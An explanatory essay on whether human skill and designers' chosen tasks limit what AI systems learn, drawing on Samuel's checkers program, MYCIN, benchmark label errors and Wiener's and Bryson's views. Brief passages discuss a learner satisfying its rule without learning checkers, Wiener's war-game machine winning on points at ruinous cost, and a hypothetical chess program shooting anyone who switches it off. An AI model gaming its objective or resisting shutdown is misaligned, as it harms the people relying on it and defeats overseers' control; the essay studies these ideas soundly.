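# Do human skills and human-chosen tasks limit what an AI system can learn?

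## The question, and where people's choices enter a learning system

A machine-learning system gets its abilities in two steps. First, people decide what the system will take in, what it will learn from and what will count as doing well. Then an automatic procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers, a little at a time, until it does well by that measure. A system that learns from people sometimes ends up better than they are. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a chess model only on games between players rated up to 1000, and the model reached a rating of about 1500.

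How much do the skills of the people behind a system, and the tasks they choose for it, limit what it can learn? Arguments about this tend to treat three separate claims as one.

The ceiling claim holds that a system cannot become more skilled than the people whose behaviour or judgement it learned from. The chess result is a counterexample to the strictest form of this claim, but one result in one game doesn't show how often the claim fails or by how much. The scope claim holds that a system learns only the tasks its designers set it. A program could outplay all its teachers at chess and still do nothing except play chess, so the scope claim can be true even if the ceiling claim is false. The target claim is about a system's character more than its limits. It holds that whatever quantity training pushed up or down shapes the system's behaviour, even on tasks nobody trained it for. A model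 that learned to predict what people write may give the usual answer even when that answer is false. Most people who write about Virgos believe in astrology, for example, and Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, noted that GPT-4 simply listed the characteristics of Virgos when someone asked for them.

A common reply to all three is that humans designed the system, which is true of every AI system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed existing definitions and found that many treat a model as an artefact produced by building or training. The OECD definition they quote allows models to come from "data and/or expert knowledge" and to be made by automated tools. "Model" therefore covers both a rulebook that a specialist wrote by hand and a network whose millions of numbers nobody chose individually.

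The fact that people designed a system doesn't settle either claim. Cunningham says machines surpassed people at arithmetic in 1642, the year of Pascal's calculator. A person chose every gear in it, but it calculated better than its maker, so the ceiling claim fails for it. The scope claim holds, because the calculator could do only arithmetic. A closer look at which choices people made, and how much of their own skill went in with each, might settle the claims.

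### Where the choices enter

ImageNet, for example, is a collection of photographs that researchers have used for over a decade to compare programs that recognise objects. Each photograph has one of 1,000 labels, such as "dough" or "wall clock", and the program has to predict it.

Before any learning starts, someone decides what the program sees and what it may do. Here it sees a single photograph, usually a crop from the centre, and must answer with one of the 1,000 names. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, describe a photograph containing a chinchilla, which the model labelled "hamster". The list has no chinchilla, so no amount of training would have let the model name that animal correctly. The choices about what the program sees and may do, together with a decision about what counts as a good answer, make up a task model, the designer's description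 of the task.

People also choose the network's design, including how many layers it has, how they connect, and which patterns it picks up easily. The design affects how the network fills the gaps between the examples it has seen, though it doesn't contain the answers. Cunningham points out that most designs fill these gaps badly. Sun and colleagues define a model as its architecture, which people specify, and its parameters, which training determines. They define a system as the model plus other parts, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. A company can therefore narrow or widen what a system does without changing what the model has learned.

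People also choose the examples and their labels. Choosing examples can be as simple as deleting every game by a strong player, as the chess experiment did. Labeling is a separate decision, because someone has to look at each photograph and choose a label such as "dough".

Some systems learn by acting instead. For these, people choose a reward, which is a number attached to outcomes, and a practice environment, such as a game or a simulator. A drone trained only in a simulator without wind will not learn about wind. Last, people choose the test questions and which answers earn marks.

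These choices carry very different amounts of human skill. A beginner can write down the rules of chess, which define the legal moves and who has won. A label reflects the judgement of whoever attached it, including their mistakes. A recorded game reflects a player's whole way of playing. If the ceiling claim holds anywhere, it should hold where the system takes in the most human skill, and training methods differ in how much they take in.

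The training target is the quantity that training pushes up or down. For the chess model it was cross-entropy, a penalty based on the probability the model gave to the move the human played. If the model gave that move a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.9). At 0.5 it is about 0.69. The penalty doesn't take winning into account, so when the human blundered, it was lower if the model had given the blunder a higher probability.

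That is a case of imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce what demonstrators did in the same situation. Another example is a driving program that learns to turn the wheel as human drivers did. A known weakness of the method, which Cunningham mentions, is that the program has no guidance in situations its demonstrators never got into, so one small error can lead to a larger one.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given "The capital of Switzerland is", it puts a high probability on "Bern". This too is imitation, but Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, stress that the model learns to mimic a group of people rather than any one person. This complicates the ceiling claim, because a group can know things that no member knows. Developers often then train the base model on answers they pay people to write. Cunningham counts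 this as imitation as well, but of a smaller group of people, who may know less about any given subject than the specialists whose text the base model learned from.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, making actions that earn more reward more likely. In self-play, for example, a backgammon program plays against copies of itself and gets a point for each win. The reward depends only on whether the program won, so no human judgement of good play enters the target. Rewards can also come from human ratings. The target then contains people's judgement of answers but not their ability to write them, and many people can tell which of two summaries is better even though they could have written neither.

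### What "better than people" can mean

A claim that a machine has surpassed people needs to specify which people. Cunningham distinguishes four standards. He measures error as the squared distance between an answer and the truth, averaged over questions. Each standard requires the machine's error to be no larger than a human error figure, but they differ in how they compute that figure.

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people answer 90, 120 and 102. Their squared errors are 100, 400 and 4, which average 168. A machine achieves what he calls weak superhuman performance if its squared error is below that average. The medium standard uses the squared error of the people's mean answer, which is 104, so the machine's error must be below 16. The strong standard uses the squared error of the best person, which is 4. A machine whose answer is 105 has a squared error of 25 and meets only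 the weak standard. An answer of 103 has a squared error of 9, which meets the weak and medium standards but not the strong one.

With only one question, the fourth standard, super-strong, is the same as the third, because the best person overall is also the best person on that question. To tell them apart, we need a second question. Its true answer is again 100, and the same three people, in the same order, answer 99, 90 and 111.

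| Standard | The machine's error must be no larger than | First question alone | Both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of people's errors | 168 | 121 |
| Medium | the error of people's average answer | 16 | 8 |
| Strong | the error of the best single person | 4 | 50.5 |
| Super-strong | the error of the best person on each question | 4 | 2.5 |

The person who did best on the first question was far off on the second. Over both questions, the best individual is the one who said 90 and then 99, with an average error of 50.5, while the super-strong standard uses a different person for each question. The medium and strong standards have also changed places. On the first question it was harder to beat the best person than the average answer, but over both questions it is much easier. This is why Cunningham says that nobody can rank those two standards in general. The weak standard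 is never the hardest to meet, because neither the average answer nor the best person can have a larger error than the average person's.

Cunningham thinks that imitation can easily clear the first three bars, by averaging out noise and combining expertise, and that the fourth would take more (he proposes five mechanisms in all). Averaging alone can sometimes clear the fourth. On the second question above, the three answers average exactly 100, so the average beats all three people. But averaging would do this reliably only if people's errors cancelled that neatly on question after question.

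Squared error suits numerical answers, and other tasks need other measures, such as games won or labels matched. The same four-way choice applies to these measures, but it is not always explicit in published claims. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), models count as "superhuman" on many benchmarks because they exceed average human accuracy, which is the weak standard. A chess program that defeats the world champion comes close to meeting the strong standard.

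Sometimes one scoreboard mixes standards. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human scores on SuperGLUE in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*. SuperGLUE is a set of ten language-understanding tasks, and the best systems of the time outscored people on six of them. On one task the human score was the average of individual annotators' scores. On most of the others it came from a majority vote, usually among five people, which is roughly the medium standard. The people had also answered far fewer questions than the machines, in one case about 3% of the test, and workers on another task earned $3.60 an hour. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the results gave no real evidence that language models were superhuman, or that they weren't.

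### Tests that score agreement with people

All four standards assume that somebody knows the truth. Many tests treat human labellers' answers as the truth, so a machine loses a mark whenever it disagrees with them, even when it is right. If the labellers are wrong on 5% of the items, a machine that answers every item correctly scores 95%, while one that gives the labellers' answers, mistakes included, scores 100%.

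Vasudevan and colleagues measured how much this matters on ImageNet. Five reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes that one large model made on a subset of images for which experts had already listed several acceptable labels. One photograph of an unbaked bagel was labelled "dough", and the model had answered "bagel". In 298 cases, or 44%, the reviewers found that the model was right, the matter was unclear or the official label was at fault. Of the remaining 378 mistakes, about 41% were major ones that most people would not make. The raw score therefore understated the model's accuracy and did not separate its real mistakes from the apparent ones.

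Making a test harder can increase its share of wrong labels, because benchmark builders often keep only the examples that current models get wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) checked this practice against a new human relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, in which 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images where all 66 ordinary classifiers he tried disagreed with the original label, 61% were mislabelled. Only 11% were correctly labelled photographs of one object, which are the hard examples a benchmark builder wants.

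If 11.1% of the labels name an object that isn't in the photograph, a classifier that never named an absent object could score no more than about 89% on the original test. The model in the dough study scored 89.5%, slightly above that limit. The margin depends on which relabelling one trusts, but an earlier one that Guo also used found more wrong labels, 15.7%, which would lower the limit further. So some of the model's score probably comes from repeating the labellers' errors, presumably because its training labels contain errors of the same kind. Near the top of such a test, a higher score may mean that a model copies people more closely but describes the photographs less accurately.

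*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) describes a way to show that a machine is more accurate than the average human annotator without knowing the true labels. The method uses how often annotators agree with each other to set an upper limit on their average accuracy. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so if annotators tend to be right on the same items, any two of them agree at least as often as the product of their accuracies. If pairs in a large pool agree on 81% of items, for example, the annotators' average accuracy can be at most about 90%. The machine's rate of agreement with the pooled human labels serves as a lower limit on its true accuracy. If that lower limit is higher than the annotators' upper limit, the machine is more accurate than the average annotator.

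Xu and colleagues put the average annotator's accuracy at no more than 90.4%, and one model's at no less than 91.9%, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Their argument also assumes that where the pooled label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true answer than that particular wrong one. This could be false for a model that has learned its labellers' mistakes, and Xu and colleagues could check it only on toy tasks with known answers, such as picking out the most common colour in an image. Even when all the assumptions hold, the method can show only that a model meets the weak standard.

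Some questions have no answer beyond human judgment. Cunningham argues that a sentence means roughly what the average reader takes it to mean, so a machine can hardly know the meaning better than everyone. It can still beat individual readers by being more consistent, or beat amateurs when experts set the answer key. With photographs, however, whether a dog stood in front of the camera is a fact about the world, and the label is one person's opinion of it. Cunningham suggests testing people and machines on new photographs of known dogs, or on blurred versions of old photographs. He proposed this because he could find little evidence on whether machines surpass people at such tasks, since a test scored against human labels would not show it.

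Automatic checks replace human labellers in marking answers, but people still write the checks. SWE-bench Verified scores programs on real software repairs by running tests on the repaired code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's problems, chosen from those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. Problems written by expert mathematicians also contain errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the page for its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch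 AI believed most of the flags were correct. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) shows that the group corrected 135 problems and removed 12 a month later. A proof or recalculation can at least expose a wrong answer in mathematics, whereas no such check can settle when dough becomes a bagel.

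## Samuel's checkers program and the claim that machines do only what they are told

In the 1840s the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her remark is the classic statement of the view that a machine does only what people tell it to do.

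Lovelace's claim allowed that the engine could calculate better than its makers, as Pascal's calculator did, provided that a person supplied the series of operations. In the same notes, she discussed calculations of the moon's motion in which astronomers' published figures disagreed, and she expected the engine to eliminate errors in such work. Her objection was that it could not find the method for itself.

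### Turing's replies to Lovelace

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered Lovelace about a century later, while discussing whether machines could think. He agreed that she had seen no evidence of a machine that could learn, but pointed out that this didn't show the Analytical Engine couldn't learn. With enough storage and speed, it could have imitated any other digital computer, so if any digital computer can learn, the engine could have learned too, given a suitable program.

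Turing then took up two variants of the objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work hadn't come from something they were taught, or from following well-known principles. The second is that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what to expect. He thought this variant rested on the false assumption that a person who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

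Surprise is weak evidence against Lovelace's claim, because a calculator can also surprise its user. Turing's point about learning is much stronger. He proposed writing a simple program, like a child's mind, and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Nobody would have ordered the particular behaviour the machine ended up with, so it would be strange to say it could do only what we know how to order.

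A computer follows rules, so it is hard to see how learning could change them. Turing answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, while the rules that govern the changes stay the same. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States. He had taught one such "child machine" a few things, but by a method he considered too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

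### How the checkers program chose a move

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built a program that did what Turing had described. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine play to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program.

No computer could follow every possible game of checkers to its end, so the program normally looked at least three moves ahead and estimated how good the resulting boards were. It looked further when a capture was pending, up to a limit of 20 moves. It then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would pick the reply with the lowest score. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to boards worth 8 or −5, and another allows replies worth 3 or 2. The program chooses the second move, because the opponent would answer the first with the reply worth −5.

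The program calculated the score from features, which are numbers that each describe one aspect of the position, such as how many more squares one side can move to than the other. It multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. The most important feature was piece advantage, which counted a king as one and a half ordinary pieces. Samuel had also tried scoring boards by abstract schemes that ignored the usual concepts of checkers, but none of them worked.

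### Learning by memory and by changing weights

Rote learning was the simpler of Samuel's two learning methods. The program stored board positions it had encountered, along with the scores its look-ahead had given them. If a later three-move search ended at a stored position whose score came from another three-move search, the program in effect looked six moves ahead.

This worked only after Samuel had given the program what he called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, almost every line of play leads to a win eventually, and nothing in the program's scoring favoured the quicker wins. He made the program lower a position's score slightly for each move needed to reach it, so it hurried when winning and delayed when losing. After storing about 53,000 boards, it played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated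 it a "better-than-average novice, but definitely not" an expert.

The second method changed the weights. The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during each game, while Beta's stayed fixed. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero, to push it out of what was probably a dead end.

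Alpha detected errors in its weights by comparing two of its own estimates, without help from a person. It saved its score for the current board, and at its next turn it compared this with the score it got by looking ahead. The program treated the later score as better because it took more of the game into account. Samuel called the difference delta. If delta was positive, the first score had been too low, so the features that had raised it should get more weight and those that had lowered it should get less.

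Here is an example with invented numbers and two features, mobility and control of the centre. The sides have equal pieces. Alpha can move to three more squares than its opponent, so mobility is +3, but it has two fewer pieces in the centre, so centre control is −2. With weights of 8 and 4, the board scores 3 × 8 − 2 × 4 = 16. At the next turn, looking ahead gives a score of 30, so delta is 30 − 16 = +14.

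For each feature the program kept a correlation, a running measure of how often the feature's contribution had the same sign as delta. To update it, the program added (*s* − old)/*N* to the old value, where *s* is +1 if the signs matched and −1 if they didn't. *N* was 16 for a new feature and rose in steps to 256, so each move changed the correlation less as evidence built up. The feature with the largest correlation got a fixed maximum weight, and the program scaled the others down by powers of two. If the largest correlation was between one and two times a feature's own, that feature got half the maximum weight, and if it was between two and three times, the feature got a quarter.

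| | Mobility | Centre control |
|---|---|---|
| Value on this board | +3 | −2 |
| Correlation before | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Weight before | 8 | 4 |
| Correlation after (*N* = 16) | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Weight after | 8 | 2 |

Mobility's correlation was 1.6 times that of centre control before the move and about 2.5 times afterwards, so the weight of centre control falls from 4 to 2. The same board now scores 3 × 8 − 2 × 2 = 20, which is closer to 30. If a correlation became negative, the program reversed the feature's sign, so it could find that a feature Samuel had listed as an advantage was a disadvantage.

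None of this required anyone to judge whether a move was good. Samuel also chose not to give the program standard openings. For the rote-learning tests, he did use recorded expert games to choose the fixed weights, by checking how highly different formulas rated the experts' moves. In the weight-learning tests, he used such games only to measure progress. The program could, in principle, learn to play better than Samuel because its corrections came from the rules of the game and from search, which his own ability at checkers didn't limit.

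### How well it played

Samuel described the play in the first seven test games as extremely poor. By the third set of seven, fairly good amateurs found the program "tricky but beatable", and by the end of 28 games it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. But its learning was erratic. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them later regained it with the opposite sign.

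Samuel traced part of the trouble to bad play by the opponent. When an opponent blundered, delta became positive and the program wrongly credited its own features. Among other fixes, he made the program more cautious about positive deltas and had it try new features less often. In the next 28 games, Alpha beat Beta 18 times, lost four and drew six. Samuel warned that these results weren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's weights in some of the tests.

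Even after 28 games, the weight-learning version could not win with two kings against one when the lone king was in a corner with room to defend itself. The claim that the program could outplay Samuel is believable, but it rests on his own assessment. He gave no record of a match between himself and the program and no measure of his own skill, so beating him may have required only modest play.

The program's best-known win came in 1962 against Robert Nealey, whom accounts of the game presented as one of America's best players. Later writers on computer checkers doubted that description, and Nealey won a rematch the following year. In 1967, Samuel reported great improvement in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* but wrote that the program was "still unable to outplay checker masters". The claim that human skill sets a ceiling therefore fails if it refers to the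 skill of this program's author, but not if it refers to the skill of the best human players.

### What Samuel had to supply

Apart from piece advantage, the program had a list of 38 features. It used 16 at a time and kept 22 in reserve. After each move it put a mark against the active feature with the lowest correlation. Once a feature had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and brought in the one at the top.

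The program could therefore choose features as well as weight them, but Samuel had written every item on the list. Some items combined two simpler features, such as good mobility and control of the centre. He chose the few combinations that the program used from 1,404 possible ones. He acknowledged that a critic might want the program to generate its own features, but wrote that nobody had found a satisfactory way to do it. Expert players also seemed to use concepts that he couldn't define well enough to program. If a concept was missing from the list and no mixture of the listed features could approximate it, more practice would not help. Much later programs for Go and Diplomacy learned their own features through self-play, so this limit does not apply to all learning machines.

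Samuel also stopped the program from changing the piece-advantage feature. If the feature's sign had been reversed, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and practice would only have made it better at that game. Samuel regarded the sign as one of the instructions that defined the task.

Another reason to keep this feature fixed was that the program could otherwise have satisfied its learning rule without learning anything about checkers. The rule rewarded agreement between earlier and later scores, and scores that never changed would always agree. In a footnote, Samuel observed that without this fixed feature, the program might keep only features that had nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board.

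### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

In May 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Science* that learning machines can go beyond their makers' understanding. His article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), opened with a warning that they might develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". Samuel replied in the same journal later that year. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its makers' intentions, or lesser aims that it derives from those intentions by rules they wrote.

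The checkers program gives Wiener some support. Samuel could not have written down the final weights in advance, and the weight-learning version never came to play conventionally. But he could still understand what it had learned, because it regularly printed its 12 leading features with their correlations, and he had defined each feature himself. When the learning went wrong, he could find causes and fix them. A system that invented its own features would have been harder to understand.

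Samuel was right that the program's goal came from him. It played to win because he had defined winning for it, and practice did not change that. But he treated instructions and intentions as the same thing, and his own paper shows that they can differ. The version that moved its pieces aimlessly when it had two kings against one was following its instructions but not doing what he intended. The same would be true of a version that counted the squares on the board.

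Wiener also worried about this gap. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* quotes his example of a machine that learns to fight a war by playing a war game. If the rules for victory don't match what a country really wants, he wrote, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its own survival. A machine could do this without a will of its own, so Samuel's reply that machines have none doesn't answer the worry. The gap did little harm in checkers, because the rules define exactly what counts as a win and Samuel could watch the games.

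### Bryson's view of AI as an artefact

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, defends a modern version of Samuel's position. In *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson and Theodorou (2019) define AI as intelligence in an artefact, something people built intentionally, and they include systems that learn. Their argument covers both what such systems can do and who must answer for them.

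First, a system's architecture, the way its designers divide it into components and connect them, can limit it to the knowledge and actions that make sense for its application. A car's navigation component can learn about traffic without being able to alter its map of the roads or steer the car. Bryson and Theodorou argue that such limits also make learning faster, because the system has fewer possibilities to search. They see the same kind of limits in animals. Pigeons can learn to peck for food and to flap their wings to escape a shock, but not to flap for food or peck to escape a shock. Bryson and Theodorou also reject the story of a chess program that learns to shoot anyone who tries to switch it off. They say no system for learning chess has a representation of a power switch or access to a gun.

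Samuel's program fits this description. Nothing in its features referred to the computer or the people around it, so it could not learn about them. This supports the scope claim but not the ceiling claim. Samuel also chose this narrow scope. He described two approaches to machine learning: randomly connected networks, which might lead to general-purpose learning machines, and highly organised systems that learn only certain specific things. He chose the second because it was practical at the time, and accepted that he would have to reprogram the system for each new application. Bryson, in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, a 2026 set of slides, stresses that deep learning and transformers, the network design behind today's language models, are engineered too. They are, but engineers can build systems with a wide scope as well as a narrow one.

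The second part is that responsibility stays with the people who build, own or operate a system. In an interview for Carnegie Council's *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), Bryson described AI as an extension of corporate intelligence, not an entity in its own right. She warns in her slides that people often use AI to blur who is accountable. She describes responsibility as something members of a society assign to one another to maintain that society. A result in checkers could not prove such a claim, but it can test one argument against it, that makers stop being responsible once a machine surpasses them.

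The checkers case counts against that argument. Samuel chose the game, the goal, the features and the rule for changing the weights, and these remained his choices after the program became the better player. If the program had caused harm, its greater skill at checkers would not have excused him. The case therefore supports Bryson's claim about responsibility. However, Samuel's report that his program outplayed him is evidence against the idea that a maker's skill limits what the machine can achieve.

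## MYCIN, a medical program written from doctors' rules

Samuel listed the features of a good checkers position himself, but his program learned their weights through practice. In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built a program called MYCIN almost entirely from what medical specialists told them. It advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for severe infections, often before a laboratory had identified the cause. MYCIN is a favourable case for the ceiling claim because people had typed in all its medical knowledge and it didn't learn from its cases.

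In *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?*, Bier, Kantor and colleagues (2019) accept that hand-written rules can make decisions faster and more consistent. But they argue that programs of this kind "could never significantly outperform the best human experts", because they depended on knowledge that people had supplied.

### How a specialist's knowledge became a rule

The Stanford group stored medical knowledge as if-then rules, separate from the code that applied them, so changing a rule didn't require rewriting the program. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975, which Shortliffe describes in *Details of the Consultation System*, and almost 500 by 1978.

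Specialists usually wrote the rules with a knowledge engineer, a programmer who had learned enough about infections to ask sensible questions. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by the program's builders, describes their routine. The specialist proposed a new rule or a correction, and the engineer entered it and reran old cases to check that it hadn't made any of the results worse. The specialist then tried new cases until the program made a mistake, and the two started again.

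The chapter reproduces a 1974 session in which a user enters a rule about an unidentified organism. It has four conditions:

- the organism is a gram-negative rod, meaning a rod-shaped bacterium that doesn't hold the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain
- it grows without oxygen
- it came from the patient's blood
- it probably entered the body through the gut

If all four conditions hold, the organism is probably a *Bacteroides*, a common gut bacterium. The program prompted the user to rate the certainty of this conclusion from 1 to 10. The user typed 9, and the program stored the rule with a certainty factor of 0.9.

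Certainty factors run from −1 to +1 and aren't probabilities. The group asked specialists how much more strongly they would believe a rule's conclusion once they knew that its conditions held. The answers also reflected how dangerous it would be to miss an infection. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the rule for burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, partly because this bacterium often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics.

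Suppose a doctor is sure of the first three conditions in the *Bacteroides* rule but only 0.7 certain that the organism came through the gut. MYCIN multiplies the certainty of the weakest condition by the rule's certainty factor, which gives 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If another rule supports the same conclusion with a strength of 0.4, MYCIN combines the two numbers, *x* and *y*, as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so each new piece of support closes part of the remaining gap to 1. Here the result is 0.63 + 0.4 × 0.37, or about 0.78.

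The group had to repair this arithmetic by hand as well. In the early version, eight or nine rules in favour of a conclusion could raise its certainty to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of −0.8 then lowered it to 0.199. MYCIN ignored anything below 0.2, so one contrary rule could cancel all the other evidence. Bill van Melle, a member of the group, changed the formula so that the same evidence gave about 0.99. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later described the scheme's theoretical flaws and showed that belief networks, which rest on probability theory, overcome many of them.

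MYCIN's decisions hardly changed when members of the group made the certainty factors much coarser, so the exact numbers mattered little. Most of the medical skill was in the choice of the rules' conditions and conclusions.

### The blinded evaluation

In two early studies, specialists approved about 75% of MYCIN's advice. The MYCIN group found this disappointing, but nobody knew how a human expert would score, and the specialists knew they were judging a computer's advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a third study, published in 1979, that dealt with both problems.

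A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. MYCIN and eight people each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The people were five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a hospital resident and a medical student, and they could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. Yu and colleagues added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

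Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on treating meningitis, then rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They didn't know who had written which prescription, or that one prescriber was a program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment (out of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
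|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty members | 42.5% to 62.5%, mean 55.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first with 52 favourable ratings, but the best faculty member received 50. The study found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers as a whole, which is much weaker than finding that MYCIN was better than the faculty. The doctors who treated the patients also missed nothing, but they did so by prescribing several broad-acting drugs at once. In six of the eight cases where they gave two or three drugs, one or none would have been enough.

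The judges also often disagreed with each other. In *The Problem of Evaluation*, the builders report that two judges agreed about a prescription 59% of the time on average. The judges approved 428 of the 800 prescriptions they marked, so two people approving at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. With so much disagreement, nobody could score near 100%, and differences between good prescribers were hard to detect.

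A later analysis scored each judge's own recommendations using the other judges' marks, wherever a recommendation matched a prescription they had marked. Half of the judges scored higher than all ten prescribers, including MYCIN. This comparison may overstate the judges' skill, because they could have looked at the ten prescriptions before making their own recommendations. Still, it is hard to argue from this study that MYCIN was better than the best specialists in the country. It seems to have been about as good as a strong university department, on paper and in one narrow field.

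### Why a program made of experts' rules could match them

Even that result needs explaining, because MYCIN's rules came from people like the ones it was compared with. Part of the explanation is that the rules didn't all come from one person. Yu and colleagues write that the meningitis rules drew on specialists' experience, published series of cases and hundreds of records from three hospitals. The rules also included very recent findings. One case called for a combination of two antifungal drugs at a dose that had so far appeared only in specialist journals.

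The program also applied every relevant rule each time. Seven times in the study, someone failed to treat a treatable organism, and five of those failures involved the same case of tuberculous meningitis. One clue to tuberculosis was a week of headaches and other neurological symptoms before arrival at hospital. A doctor who doesn't think of tuberculosis may give that detail little weight, but MYCIN checked for risk factors every time. The people in the study had textbooks in front of them, so they probably missed the disease because they didn't think of it, not because they lacked information.

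The scoring may also have helped the program, since it measured agreement with a divided panel. A program that draws on many sources will tend to recommend what most specialists would accept, while an individual's habits may put off some of the judges. The study can't separate these explanations. But pooling and consistency alone could let a program do better than one of its sources, even if everything in it was already known to some specialist. Bier and colleagues may be right that there is a limit, but it would be set by the contributors' combined knowledge, which is more than any individual specialist has.

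The scope claim fits MYCIN much better. MYCIN could name only the 120 organisms on a fixed list, and its rules linked only 25 of them directly to evidence. The group reused the reasoning code for other subjects, such as tests of lung function, but each subject needed a new set of rules.

### Why writing rules by hand stalled

MYCIN never went into routine use. The group stopped developing its medical rules in 1978 without having tested the program on hospital wards. Practical problems were a bigger obstacle than accuracy. The program ran only on expensive research computers, and a doctor usually had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions.

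Adding knowledge was also slow. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls it "the critical bottleneck" in making such programs. Specialists found it easier to criticise advice about a particular patient than to state general rules, and their first rules were often too broad. The group had no tool for reconciling specialists who thought about a problem in different terms, and its best solution was to put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent. A new rule could also interact with old ones and spoil advice that had been good.

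MYCIN also lacked common knowledge that the group had not thought to write down. The group had included a rule that male patients are not pregnant. But when John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus, had come from a male patient, MYCIN accepted it. A doctor would object at once, without having learned a rule about it. The group could have added a check for amniotic fluid, but people have an enormous amount of such knowledge and usually notice it only when someone gets it wrong.

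Knowledge engineers responded by writing down more than the rules. In MYCIN, definitions, causes and statistical associations could all take the same if-then form, and there was no explicit statement of the overall strategy for reaching a diagnosis. William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, reorganised its knowledge in a successor called NEOMYCIN, partly to make that strategy explicit. KADS, a European project that began in the 1980s, developed a general method for separating kinds of knowledge in this way.

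Engineers using KADS described the expertise before they built the program. They listed the concepts of the subject, such as diseases and symptoms, and how they were related. Separately, they described the steps of reasoning, such as turning a temperature of 39.5°C into "fever" or comparing the findings with what each disease would predict. They then specified the order of the steps and when to repeat them. Finding a fault in a car involves many of the same steps as diagnosing a patient, so KADS offered templates that engineers could reuse. These descriptions go beyond the task models discussed earlier because they also prescribe how to reason. Engineers could use KADS to work out what to ask the specialist, but they still needed the specialist to be able to answer.

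The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that specialists can't state their expertise as rules. They thought that people follow rules as beginners, but with experience come to recognise whole situations by their similarity to earlier ones and respond without working through any rules. On this view, an expert pressed for rules will give the ones that beginners use, and a program built from those might become competent but never expert.

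MYCIN's scores are evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Its rules were good enough that blinded specialists rated its prescriptions on a par with those of a university faculty. But the study left out much of the skill that the Dreyfus brothers had in mind, because people had examined the patients, noticed what was important and written it down before MYCIN began. One judge in an earlier study complained, "You'd have to see a patient like this in order to judge."

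The brothers were largely right that it is hard to get experts to state what they know, and that the rules leave out a lot of background knowledge. Their argument is weaker as a claim about the limits of machines in general, because a program can acquire an expert's knowledge without the expert putting it into words. Cunningham points out that most knowledge of this kind is tacit, but a model that accurately predicts a person's judgements must contain some of it.

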